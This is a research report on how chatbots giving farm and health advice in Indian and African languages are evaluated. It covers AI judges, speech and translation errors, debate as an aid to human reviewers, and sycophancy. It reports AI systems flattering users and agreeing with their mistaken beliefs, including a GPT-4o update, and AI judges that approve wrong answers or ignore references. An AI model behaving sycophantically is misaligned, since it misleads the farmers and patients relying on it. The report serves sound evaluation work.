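The AI judge receives the question, the chatbot's answer and a list of criteria, such as correctness and completeness. It returns a score for each criterion, usually with a short explanation. In another common design, it sees two answers and picks the better one. If it also gets a reference answer, it mainly has to compare two texts, which takes little knowledge of farming. Without a reference answer, it has to rely on its training, which covers a lot of agronomy but gives it no first-hand knowledge of conditions in a place like Bihar.

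The chatbot and the judge often have the same gaps because they learned from much the same web pages and books. If those pages contain little about the products approved in Bihar, the chatbot may name a plausible product, and the judge may pass it because it sounds plausible. Both will also treat an outdated dose as correct if it appears on hundreds of pages. Using a judge from a different company avoids the known problem of a model preferring its own writing, but it doesn't fill the gaps in the training data.

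Even giving an AI judge a reference answer doesn't fully solve this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of research on AI judges, notes that they sometimes ignore the reference and go by their own knowledge. It advises against using AI judges where the two are likely to conflict. Questions that depend on local knowledge are a clear case, since the expert's answer is most valuable where it differs from what a model would have guessed.

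### Agronomists and an AI judge on the same answers

The agronomists in the AIEP programme had rated every model's answers highly, with no significant differences between models. Collis and colleagues also had an AI judge rate the answers. Its average ratings were similar to the agronomists', though sometimes slightly lower, and the two sets of ratings had only a low to medium correlation. The team concludes that an AI judge can be a good substitute for experts, and even for reference answers, when a broad assessment is enough, but that finding finer differences between models requires more precise tests.

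That may be fair for broad assessments, but matching averages don't show that a judge can find dangerous answers. Suppose agronomists reject 10 answers out of 100, and the judge rejects a different 10. Both approve 90%, and they agree on 80 of the 100 answers. But the judge has approved every answer the agronomists rejected, so its false approval rate is 100%.

A correlation would reveal a judge that bad, but not one that is only somewhat better. If 4 of the 10 answers the judge rejected were among the 10 the agronomists rejected, the correlation would be 0.33, and the judge would still accept 6 of the 10 bad answers.

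The AIEP figures don't prove that the judge was bad at this either, because when nearly every answer gets high marks, small disagreements between a 4 and a 5 can lower the correlation. Finding the false approval rate would require giving the judge many answers with known serious errors and counting how many it passed.

### African and Indian languages

Researchers have mostly checked AI judges in English. The 2026 survey covers 33 papers that used AI judges in several languages or in low-resource languages. In 23 of these, researchers compared the judge with human or expert labels in at least one language, though not always in every language they used it for. Eight papers had no such comparison, including three that scored answers in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba.

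Where researchers did compare judges with people, agreement ranged from very high to almost none. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the judge had to decide. In *Script Gap* (2025), the judge had to decide whether a medical triage model had understood a patient's message in an Indian language typed in Roman letters. It was told to ignore whether the triage decision was right. It agreed with human annotators 85.8% of the time, ranging from 75% in Nepali to 95% in Hindi, though with only 20 messages per language. Cohen's kappa was 0.705, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

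*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to sort the turns of clinical conversations into categories. Its agreement with people was 0.85 in English, 0.81 in Hindi and 0.80 in Telugu, while agreement between two human annotators was only about 0.7. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), AI judges decided whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation or refused it. They usually matched people more than 85% of the time, but did worse and less consistently in Igbo. For these tasks, the judge needed to understand the language, but the text contained nearly everything else it needed.

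Agreement was much lower when the judge had to rate the quality of health advice. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three models to 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. GPT-4o and an Indian model, Sarvam-M, scored the responses without reference answers, and both gave almost everything near-top marks. The judges' scores correlated with native speakers' scores at only about 0.13, but with each other at 0.40. This fits the idea that models share blind spots. However, the native speakers were community members rather than clinicians, so the low correlation doesn't show who was right about the medicine. The judges and the native speakers did agree on which model was worst.

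In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator scored 1,238 answers on four criteria, and how closely they seemed to agree depended heavily on the statistic used. On one criterion, the weighted kappa was 0.83. On two others, the scores were identical for 60% of the answers and within a point of each other for roughly 90%, but the weighted kappa was only about 0.1 and Gemini's average score was about ten times the human's. On the fourth, the correlation was 0.88, but Gemini's average was twice the human's, so the correlation alone would not have shown how lenient Gemini was.

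An AI judge can also be consistent without agreeing with people. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an AI judge marked passages in AI-generated stories for African communities, and it marked mostly the same passages in each of three runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, its exact matches with the human marks scored 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in isiXhosa. The people also disagreed a good deal among themselves, so some of the gap is because the task has no clear answers.

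AI judges are not always worse, or always more lenient, in low-resource languages. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, compared the average score of three AI judges with that of three people and found agreement no weaker in low-resource languages than in others. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which concerns language lessons in ten African languages, GPT-5.2 gave lower scores than native speakers did on most criteria. An operator therefore has to measure which way its judge errs for each language and task.

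### Medical answers with something missing

A missing warning in health advice can be as dangerous as a wrong dose, but a judge can't spot it just by checking what the answer says. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether AI judges could tell complete answers to patients from incomplete ones. They used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and the medically trained OpenBioLLM, with several scoring guides.

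The team measured success by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. Random guessing would get 0.5, and the judges got between 0.49 and 0.66. The higher figures come from a dataset in which GPT-4.1 graded the answers against clinicians' criteria. In the other dataset, where clinicians marked the omissions themselves, no judge did better than 0.56. Medical training gave OpenBioLLM no advantage.

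Some judges caught most of the incomplete answers, but only by flagging almost everything. With one scoring guide, GPT-5 Mini caught 93% of the incomplete answers in the clinicians' dataset. But 35% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, compared with 34% of the whole dataset, so a clinician who read only the flagged answers would have saved hardly any work. Clinicians using any of these judges would still have to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

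Even when an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. In one case, the clinician's objection was that the answer lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the user's abdomen, while the judge's was that it didn't mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. Comparing only their verdicts would have counted this case as agreement.

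The questions were in English. The models are not the best available now, and a stronger judge may well do better. But the result is a bad sign for cases like the child with a cough, where the answer reads well but wrongly omits any question about how fast the child is breathing.

### Correcting the judge's score

An operator can still use a flawed judge to estimate the overall share of correct answers if it knows how often the judge is wrong. To measure this, local experts mark a sample of answers as right or wrong, and the judge scores the same answers. Comparing the results shows how often the judge passes wrong answers (the false approval rate) and correct ones (the true approval rate). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these rates in a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for correcting the results of an imperfect test.

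The judge approves some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones:

- approval rate = true accuracy × true approval rate + (1 − true accuracy) × false approval rate

Solving this for the true accuracy gives:

- true accuracy = (approval rate − false approval rate) ÷ (true approval rate − false approval rate)

Suppose an AI judge approves 85% of a chatbot's answers in each of two languages, and 95% of the correct answers in each. In the language it handles better, it approves 50% of the wrong answers, so the chatbot's true accuracy is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (0.95 − 0.50), or about 78%. In the other language, it approves 70% of the wrong answers, so the true accuracy is (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (0.95 − 0.70), or 60%.

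A count of 1,000 answers in the weaker language confirms this. The judge passes 570 of the 600 right answers and 280 of the 400 wrong ones. That makes 850, the same total as in the other language, so an operator who compared approval rates would think the chatbot equally good in both.

Small changes in the false approval rate matter more as it rises:

| False approval rate | True accuracy when the judge approves 85% |
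|---|---|
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 33% |

A judge's approval rate can also understate a chatbot's accuracy. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its approval rate overstates accuracy for a chatbot that is right less than 75% of the time, and understates it for one that is right more than 75% of the time.

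The correction becomes unreliable when a judge passes wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable. The correction can also be unreliable when experts have checked too few errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendations, the checked sample for a film catalogue contained only three items of one of the two kinds. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

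The number of answers experts must check depends on the judge. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 were enough to give an interval less than ten percentage points wide. The correction would be much less precise for the weaker language above. Suppose experts check 250 random answers in that language and find 100 wrong, 70 of which the judge had passed. The corrected accuracy is 60%, plus or minus about 17 points, no matter how many more answers the judge scores. The experts' own count, 150 right out of 250, also gives 60%, but with a margin of only plus or minus 6 points.

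With a judge this poor, the operator would do better to report only the experts' figure. Lee and colleagues likewise find that their method beats expert review alone only for some combinations of error rates. The method is more useful with a better judge, or when the operator can reuse a checked sample for the next version of the chatbot. But reuse is sound only if the judge passes the new version's mistakes as often as the old one's, which it won't if the new version makes fewer but subtler mistakes. The operator also can't use a sample in Swahili to measure how the judge performs in Kikuyu.

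The formula also only estimates how many wrong answers got through. Somebody still has to find the 280.

### Showing reviewers the evidence

An operator can use AI to help the reviewer instead of replacing her. The AI might give her links to sources, a critique of the answer, or arguments for and against it. Any of these could make her more accurate, but they could also raise her confidence without improving her accuracy.

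The most encouraging results come from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people without special training in fact-checking rated 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model as accurate or inaccurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. An AI system that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, so a choice based only on overall accuracy would have favoured using the AI without the people.

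However, the AI was much less reliable on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It was right on 60.5% of them, while the people's majority vote was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore gave those 280 sentences to people and kept the AI's verdict on the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They also tried ten forms of help for the human raters. When raters saw the AI's verdict, reasoning or confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and quotations from the sources, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. But as raters improved with practice, this evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that steered them towards a verdict made them do worse.

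This suggests showing reviewers of farm and health advice the relevant passage, such as one about a pesticide, but hiding the AI's opinion of the answer. That works only if the passage exists and applies to the case. Raters in the experiment checked claims they could research online, but a reviewer can't learn from a web search which pest is in the field.

Links alone may also change attitudes more than behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that connects each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to the supporting evidence. Its 26 users trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it and their confidence did not change significantly. With so few people, the test could have missed a modest effect.

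### Critiques and research guidance

An AI critic can point out flaws that a reviewer would miss, but the reviewer then has to decide whether the critic is right. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model called CriticGPT did better than individual people. Teams of people and CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a milder kind of help. They gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions on surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of points to investigate, written by the same model.

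The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so both groups could have done as well by accepting them. Ten other people who researched the questions without any AI help got 73%. This may be partly because the list was poor. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A current model would probably write a better list.

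More worryingly, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. The authors suspect that each detail people confirmed made the whole answer seem more reliable. A reviewer of farm advice could easily look up the pest, find that the description is accurate, and become more certain about a dose that she never managed to check.

People also find it hard to notice what an AI has left out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants looked for planted errors in an AI's reasoning and had the most trouble spotting missing steps. Those who missed an error trusted the flawed reasoning about as much as sound reasoning.

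### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may be a person, picks a winner. Proponents hope that an opponent can expose a false claim more easily than the judge could spot it alone.

Recchia and colleagues tried a simple version in a separate experiment with 192 people, who could question a chatbot before deciding. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it was associated with better performance on the questions where the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones that matter for the false approval rate. That improvement came from an exploratory analysis, so the finding needs repeating.

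*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, and the team made sure that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer only half the time, did not raise accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

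Debate made people more accurate, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing between the two answers. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate added nothing. Confidence was somewhat useful as a filter. People who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of the verdicts were that confident.

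*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported better results for debate. People judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. AI judges could help operators that can't find enough reviewers, but Carro and colleagues had mixed results with them. When the judges weren't assigned any beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three.

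*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about weaker AI judges, but uses a different task. The judge sees one proposed answer and a critic's case, then decides whether the answer is correct. Reviewing farm or health advice is more like this task than like choosing between two prepared statements.

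## Errors of speech and translation

Most reviewers and AI judges work from the text of a question and an answer, often in English. They can't tell from that text whether the question changed when it was put into English, or the answer when it was put back into the farmer's language. Collis and colleagues describe a Hindi case in which a farmer may use the English word "mushroom" and pronounce it "mushraum". The software wrote down the similar-sounding *machchharon*, translated that as "mosquitoes", and looked up the wrong subject. The reviewer would see a question about mosquitoes and approve any sensible advice about them.

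Spelling variations can cause the same problem. The Hindi word for paddy appears as both *dhaan* and *dhan*, and some translation models mistranslate certain spellings as "money". Collis and colleagues saw this with the models from Google and from Bhashini, the Indian government's translation programme, and they consider these models among the best available.

### Words that sound alike

Farmers record their questions outdoors on cheap phones, often with a pump, a radio or other people in the background. Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, list the most common mix-ups in FarmerChat's recordings. These are the top five:

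| What the farmer said | What the software wrote | Times |
|---|---|---|
| *davā*, medicine or pesticide | *dāvā*, claim | 335 |
| *khād*, fertiliser | *khādya*, food | 194 |
| *bīj*, seed | *bīch*, in between | 153 |
| *pattā*, leaf | *patā*, address | 144 |
| *ropne*, to transplant | *rokne*, to stop | 88 |

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number the person said. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) tested ten systems on 10,934 FarmerChat recordings. The lowest error rate was 16% in Hindi, 33% in Telugu and 35% in Odia.

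This measure treats all words alike, so the team also calculated a weighted version. Words for crops, pests and farming practices have a weight of 4, those for soil, weather and timing 3, those for quantities and places 2, and all others 1. If the software gets only "wheat" wrong in a ten-word question, and the other nine words each have a weight of 1, the ordinary error rate is 10% and the weighted rate is 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%. Google's system came first in Hindi on the ordinary rate but fifth on the weighted one, because it made relatively more mistakes on farming words.

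Neither rate measures how often the advice would change. To estimate this, the team had GPT-4o compare the leading system's transcripts with human ones. GPT-4o rated 37% of the Hindi transcripts, 27% of the Telugu and 50% of the Odia as poor or unusable for answering the farmer. Nobody checked these ratings against human judgement, and Telugu oddly did better than Hindi despite having twice the word error rate. The later study by Singh and colleagues, which also used a language model as the judge, gives lower figures. One speech system lost the farmer's point completely in 6% of the quietest recordings and 10% of the noisiest, and partly in another 11% to 12%. Even on these figures, at least one spoken question in six reaches the chatbot with some or all of its meaning lost, without any warning to the farmer or the reviewer.

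About a fifth of the recordings contain more than one speaker, often a relative or extension worker helping with the phone, and the software may transcribe everyone's words. Isolating the farmer's voice was the most effective fix, and together with some smaller ones it cut the word error rate on these recordings by 32% to 42% for three cloud-based systems. The improved transcripts may not lead to better advice for farmers. In a small pilot with very noisy recordings, an AI judge had no preference for answers based on them, because both versions were wrong in different ways.

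### How the errors add up

A hypothetical service shows how much a reviewer of the English text can miss. Suppose that each stage of a call keeps the meaning as often as in this table, and that errors at one stage are independent of errors at the others:

| Stage | Meaning survives | Calls still right, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | 90% | 900 |
| Translation into English | 90% | 810 |
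| Answer in English | 92% | 745 |
| Translation back and speech | 92% | 686 |

The farmer gets a right answer to the question she asked in 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 69% of calls. If the chatbot answers garbled questions as accurately as intact ones, a reviewer who sees only the English question and answer, and judges them perfectly, would put the figure at 92%. The reviewer would approve 920 of the 1,000 answers, including 234 of the 314 that failed the farmer, a false approval rate of about 75%.

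Errors at different stages probably aren't independent, since a garbled transcript is harder to translate. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 90% of calls would succeed, compared with 64% if they never overlapped. An operator can find the actual success rate only by testing whole calls, from what the farmer says to what she hears back.

Some newer models go straight from recorded speech to an answer, which removes several places where meaning can get lost. But this also removes the transcript, and without one nobody can measure the stages separately. Singh and colleagues kept their transcript partly for this reason.

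### The Kikuyu speech project

Parts that test well separately can fail when combined, as happened with Kikuyu (also called Gikuyu) in the AIEP programme. According to Collis and colleagues, Digital Green and its partners Karya and Gooey.ai collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and validated 76 hours of it, with a pass rate of 81%. They used the data to fine-tune a speech model from Meta, producing the best Kikuyu speech recognition available at the time.

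Results were much poorer once the team added translation into English. Collis and colleagues suspect that accent marks were the cause. Kikuyu has a tilde on some i's and u's to show a different pronunciation, but transcribers sometimes write a short line instead, and there is no standard spelling to settle which is right. The reference transcripts contained only lines, while some speech models wrote only tildes or added extra lines. Kikuyu speakers can tell which word is meant either way, but the translation models produced substantially different English depending on the marks.

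Error rates for a language like Kikuyu are hard to interpret. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) reports that a newer Kikuyu model had a word error rate of 43% on internal tests, but got only 7.8% of characters wrong when spaces were ignored. One wrong letter or misplaced space makes a whole word count as wrong, so a Kikuyu reader would probably find the transcripts much better than 43% suggests. They might be no better as input to a translation model, since small spelling differences seem to have caused the trouble in the AIEP project.

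### Health advice in English and Hausa

A chatbot can also lose accuracy when it answers directly in the local language. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in English and in Hausa. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the 128 answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one, and −1 for a harmful one.

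Five small models that can run offline averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A frontier model accessed through Google's Gemini service fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. Two of the small models had medical training, but it did not help in Hausa, and one of the others answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili. The study is small, and the frontier model's results are incomplete because of service errors. But all five small models did much worse in Hausa, and an independent second rater found the same gap between them and the frontier model.

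An operator may choose a small model because health workers have no reliable connection. The operator then can't rely on tests of a larger model, or on tests of the same model in English.

Larger models also tend to do better in English than in African languages, though the gap varies. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) gives results in 14 African languages for models that have since been replaced. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but translation from English or French into African languages was notably harder. A service like the one in Embu needs this kind of translation after it produces an answer in English. In *AfrIFact* (2026), a test of fact-checking, models also scored higher in English, and Wolof, Twi and Yoruba were among the languages in which they did worst. GPT-5.2 did substantially better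 than the other models.

### Four ways to check

The most direct check is to have a native speaker listen to the farmer's question and the spoken answer. She would notice at once that a mushroom grower got advice about mosquitoes. In 183 of the 825 human transcriptions that Singh and colleagues audited, the transcriber had added the standard spelling next to what the farmer said. The transcribers were recognising the word the farmer meant, which complicates the scoring of speech software but is what a reviewer of advice needs to do. The reviewer also has to know which voice is the farmer's. In 47 of the 157 recordings with several speakers, the one-line transcript included somebody else's words.

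Developers can easily skip this check. *KrishokBondhu* (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone service for Bengali-speaking farmers. Experts rated 72.7% of its answers as high quality, 9.1% as moderate and 18.2% as poor, but the paper reports no error rate for speech recognition or for the spoken output. The percentages match 8, 1 and 2 answers out of 11, so the experts may have rated only 11 answers.

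Back-translation is cheaper. A person or another model translates the Swahili answer back into English, and the reviewer compares the two English versions. This can reveal a lost "not" or a changed dose, but it can miss a word with two meanings. If the English answer uses "fever", the Swahili may use *homa*, which will become "fever" again in the back-translation, although the mother may have understood "a cold". A good translator can also hide an error by guessing what a clumsy sentence was supposed to mean and writing that in fluent English. Errors in the back-translation itself can also cause false alarms.

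Even a careful translation can contain a word from the wrong language. Gabriel and colleagues kept back-translations of their Hausa questions for auditing, but one question about a traditional remedy used *agbo*, a Yoruba word that appears to have confused the models. A back-translator who knew the word could have translated it as "herbal remedy" without noticing that it wasn't Hausa.

Glossaries help with local names that general translation models don't cover. Some Bangladeshi farmers, for example, call the stem borer, a rice pest, *Magra*. *Cost-Efficient Cross-Lingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Hossain, Subhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds the standard English terms to a translated question before searching English manuals. The paper shows only three example questions, one of them about the US president, so it provides little evidence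 of how well this works.

FarmerChat's glossary is much larger, with 18,646 terms from about 100,000 Hindi questions. An AI model classified 74% of 13,904 pairs of similar-sounding terms as having different meanings. Software can't safely change "claim" to "pesticide" every time, because a farmer may really be asking about an insurance claim. Singh and colleagues therefore let the software correct only words that farmers almost never use. Across four speech systems, it changed 194 transcripts. The word error rate fell in 37, rose in 17 and stayed the same in 140. A glossary used this way can repair a word that doesn't exist, but not a real word in the wrong place, which is also harder for a reviewer to spot. The team has designed a further step that would flag doubtful crop names, chemicals and doses, and could ask the farmer to confirm them, but has not yet tested it.

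A glossary should cover units too. One of KrishokBondhu's sample answers tells onion growers to start with 1 kg of urea per hectare, which is far too little to be useful. Bangladeshi farmers often measure land in decimals, each a hundredth of an acre, and 1 kg per decimal is about 247 kg per hectare, a much more plausible dose. The error may be a mix-up of the two units.

Tests in dialect show whether a service works for people who don't speak the standard language. Hossain and colleagues' system assumes standard Bengali and makes no allowance for regional varieties such as Sylheti or Chittagonian. A test built from official documents would not expose this weakness, because those documents are also written in the standard language. *KrishokChat* (2026), a set of nearly 86,000 Bengali test items drawn from government publications, therefore has a separate set of 1,000 questions from farmers.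 An operator would still need to report results for each dialect, since a good average can hide very poor results in one of them.

### Samiksha

Local organisations and native speakers helped design and score Samiksha, an Indian evaluation of health answers. Its findings included a low correlation between its AI judges and human raters. Hamna and colleagues began by interviewing five health organisations, four of which already had chatbots. The organisations described what people ask about and what makes a good answer, but they didn't always agree. One favoured reassuring, even slightly optimistic answers, while another wanted complete facts with references.

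Fifteen native speakers, five for each of the three languages, then wrote 810 questions on topics such as pregnancy, chronic illness and care of the elderly. Many of the questions involve family and custom as well as medicine. In one, older women at home say a baby should have breast milk straight after birth, but the hospital doctors prevent it. In another, someone with dengue has heard that papaya leaves help.

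Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated replies from three models: Sarvam-M, Qwen3 from China and Meta's Llama 3.1. They answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to whether each reply was clear, helpful, accurate and complete without being too long, and recorded a voice note to explain each rating. They also compared replies in pairs and chose the better one. The team wrote no reference answers because it thought such open questions rarely had a single correct answer, and getting answers from experts would have taken too much time.

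The human raters preferred Qwen3 overall. Of the two AI judges, GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M, while Sarvam-M gave the most wins to Qwen3 rather than to itself. The human raters marked replies down for missing information, factual errors and awkward language that the AI judges tended to overlook. The human scores varied about four times as much as the AI judges' scores, which the paper attributes to finer judgement. That is probably part of the explanation, but scores also vary more when raters are inconsistent.

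The test has two gaps that matter for safety. The health organisations wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, but each model could give only one reply. None of the four ratings covers whether the model asked for those details, so one that failed to ask how fast a child was breathing could still get full marks. The questions also tended to be less urgent than those real users ask. The team had translated 260 questions from a working chatbot's logs into each language, but left them out because many depended on earlier messages.

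Samiksha has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six fields, with over 100,000 human evaluations, according to *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), one of the organisations behind Samiksha. Experts reviewed a sample of the ratings, and CIP reports that they agreed with the community raters but doesn't say how often. It would be particularly useful to know how many of the replies that the experts considered wrong had been rated accurate by the community.

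### What raters can judge without medical training

The raters found accuracy hard to assess, even though the instructions asked only whether the information seemed trustworthy based on general knowledge. They were more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. Hamna and colleagues conclude that accuracy and safety need a separate assessment by experts.

An example from CIP shows roughly which problems a reviewer can catch without legal training. A woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want to send him to jail and asks what she can do to be safe. The chatbot replies in English that under a 2005 law she can complain to a protection officer or apply to a magistrate. Anyone who speaks her language can see that the reply is in the wrong language and ignores her worry about jail. But it takes legal knowledge to add that a court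 can order the husband not to harm her without jailing him.

In the case of the child with a cough, a community rater would probably miss the medical gap, but she could point out that the family can't easily return to the clinic in three days. She might also notice that an answer is too hard to understand, which an expert can easily overlook. In the AIEP user survey, a third of farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less education were more likely to say so. But raters like Samiksha's question writers may understand an answer that an older farmer would not. They were between 19 and 36 and used chatbots regularly, and all but one had been to university.

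A clinician can help such raters by writing down in advance what each answer must and must not contain. Gabriel and colleagues did this for their Hausa questions. An answer that recommended chloroquine for malaria, for example, counted as harmful because Nigerian guidelines prohibit it. The two raters agreed well on whether answers were correct (kappa 0.70). They gave the same verdict on whether an answer was harmful 83% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.22 because most answers were harmless.

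Nearly all of the two raters' 22 disagreements concerned garbled or evasive replies to emergencies. One rater counted these replies as harmful because the patient would get no warning, while the other counted only harmful content. The team later settled this with a rule that failing to give urgent advice in an emergency is harmful. Under that rule, 25% of the small models' Hausa answers counted as harmful, compared with 38% under the original ratings.

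Such checklists work for a fixed set of questions, but when a patient asks something new, the operator still needs a clinician who understands the language.

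## Sycophancy and the ratings users give

Even when a farmer's question is transcribed and translated correctly, a chatbot can give her a bad answer because she mentioned what she believes. Suppose she describes ragged holes in her maize leaves and adds that she blames the dry weather. A sycophantic chatbot accepts her explanation and tells her how to save water, while armyworms keep eating the crop. If she hadn't mentioned the weather, the same chatbot might have identified the pest.

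### How human approval can reward agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval. People read two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices, and developers adjust the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree.

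*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for this tendency in data Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. The researchers described each pair of answers with 23 features and estimated how much each feature influenced people's choices. Other things being equal, people were modestly more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and they were also more likely to choose a truthful one.

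When the user is mistaken, these two preferences conflict, and a reviewer can favour the truthful answer only if she can tell which one it is. Suppose a farmer names the wrong pest. One answer agrees with him and the other corrects him. Reviewers who recognise the mistake all choose the correction. Of those who don't, 60% choose the answer that agrees. Then:

- share choosing the wrong answer = 60% × share who don't recognise the mistake

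| Reviewers who recognise the mistake | Reviewers who choose the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 48% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 0% | 60% |

Far fewer people would notice a false statement about a rice pest in Bihar than one about a capital city. Once fewer than one reviewer in six recognises the mistake, the wrong answer wins most comparisons, and training rewards it.

The 60% figure is invented, and the real preference for agreement may be weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human choices. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. If only 52% of the uninformed reviewers favoured agreement, agreement would win only when fewer than 4% of all reviewers recognised the mistake. A share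 that low is plausible when the advice depends on local knowledge.

Ratings from ordinary users can make the problem worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had helped weaken the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

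### A false premise in the question

One way to test for sycophancy is to ask a question that assumes something false. A farmer might ask which insecticide to use against rust on her beans. Rust is a fungus, so no insecticide will cure it. A mother might ask how much amoxicillin to give for a cold, though antibiotics don't work on colds. The chatbot passes if it corrects the premise and fails if it names a product and a dose, even if the dose is sensible.

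Whoever writes the questions has to know which premises are false, and sometimes that takes local knowledge. In other cases the message alone is enough to spot the problem. *KrishokTech* (2026), which describes an advice system for Bengali-speaking farmers, gives the example of a farmer attaching a photo of a rice leaf while asking about a potato disease. The system can ask for more detail, request confirmation or refer the farmer elsewhere before it gives any advice.

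Older models did badly on medical questions of this kind. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) presented 585 cancer questions with false premises, and no leading model at the time corrected more than 30% of them. For *Safer in Translation?* (Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), native speakers translated 500 of the questions into Hindi, Marathi, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. GPT-4o corrected between 78% and 86% of the false premises in these languages, compared with a published 6% in English.

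An improvement this large is hard to believe. The researchers credit the grammar of the Indian languages, which they think makes it easier to deny a premise. But the English questions were designed to trick models, and the tricks may not work in translation. The researchers also gave their AI judge the original English instructions without recalibrating it for each language, and the English figure comes from the original study rather than from the same 500 questions. A safer finding is that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected only 10% to 15% of the false premises in Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, while GPT-4o corrected over 80%. An operator that switches to a cheaper model can't assume it will correct users as often.

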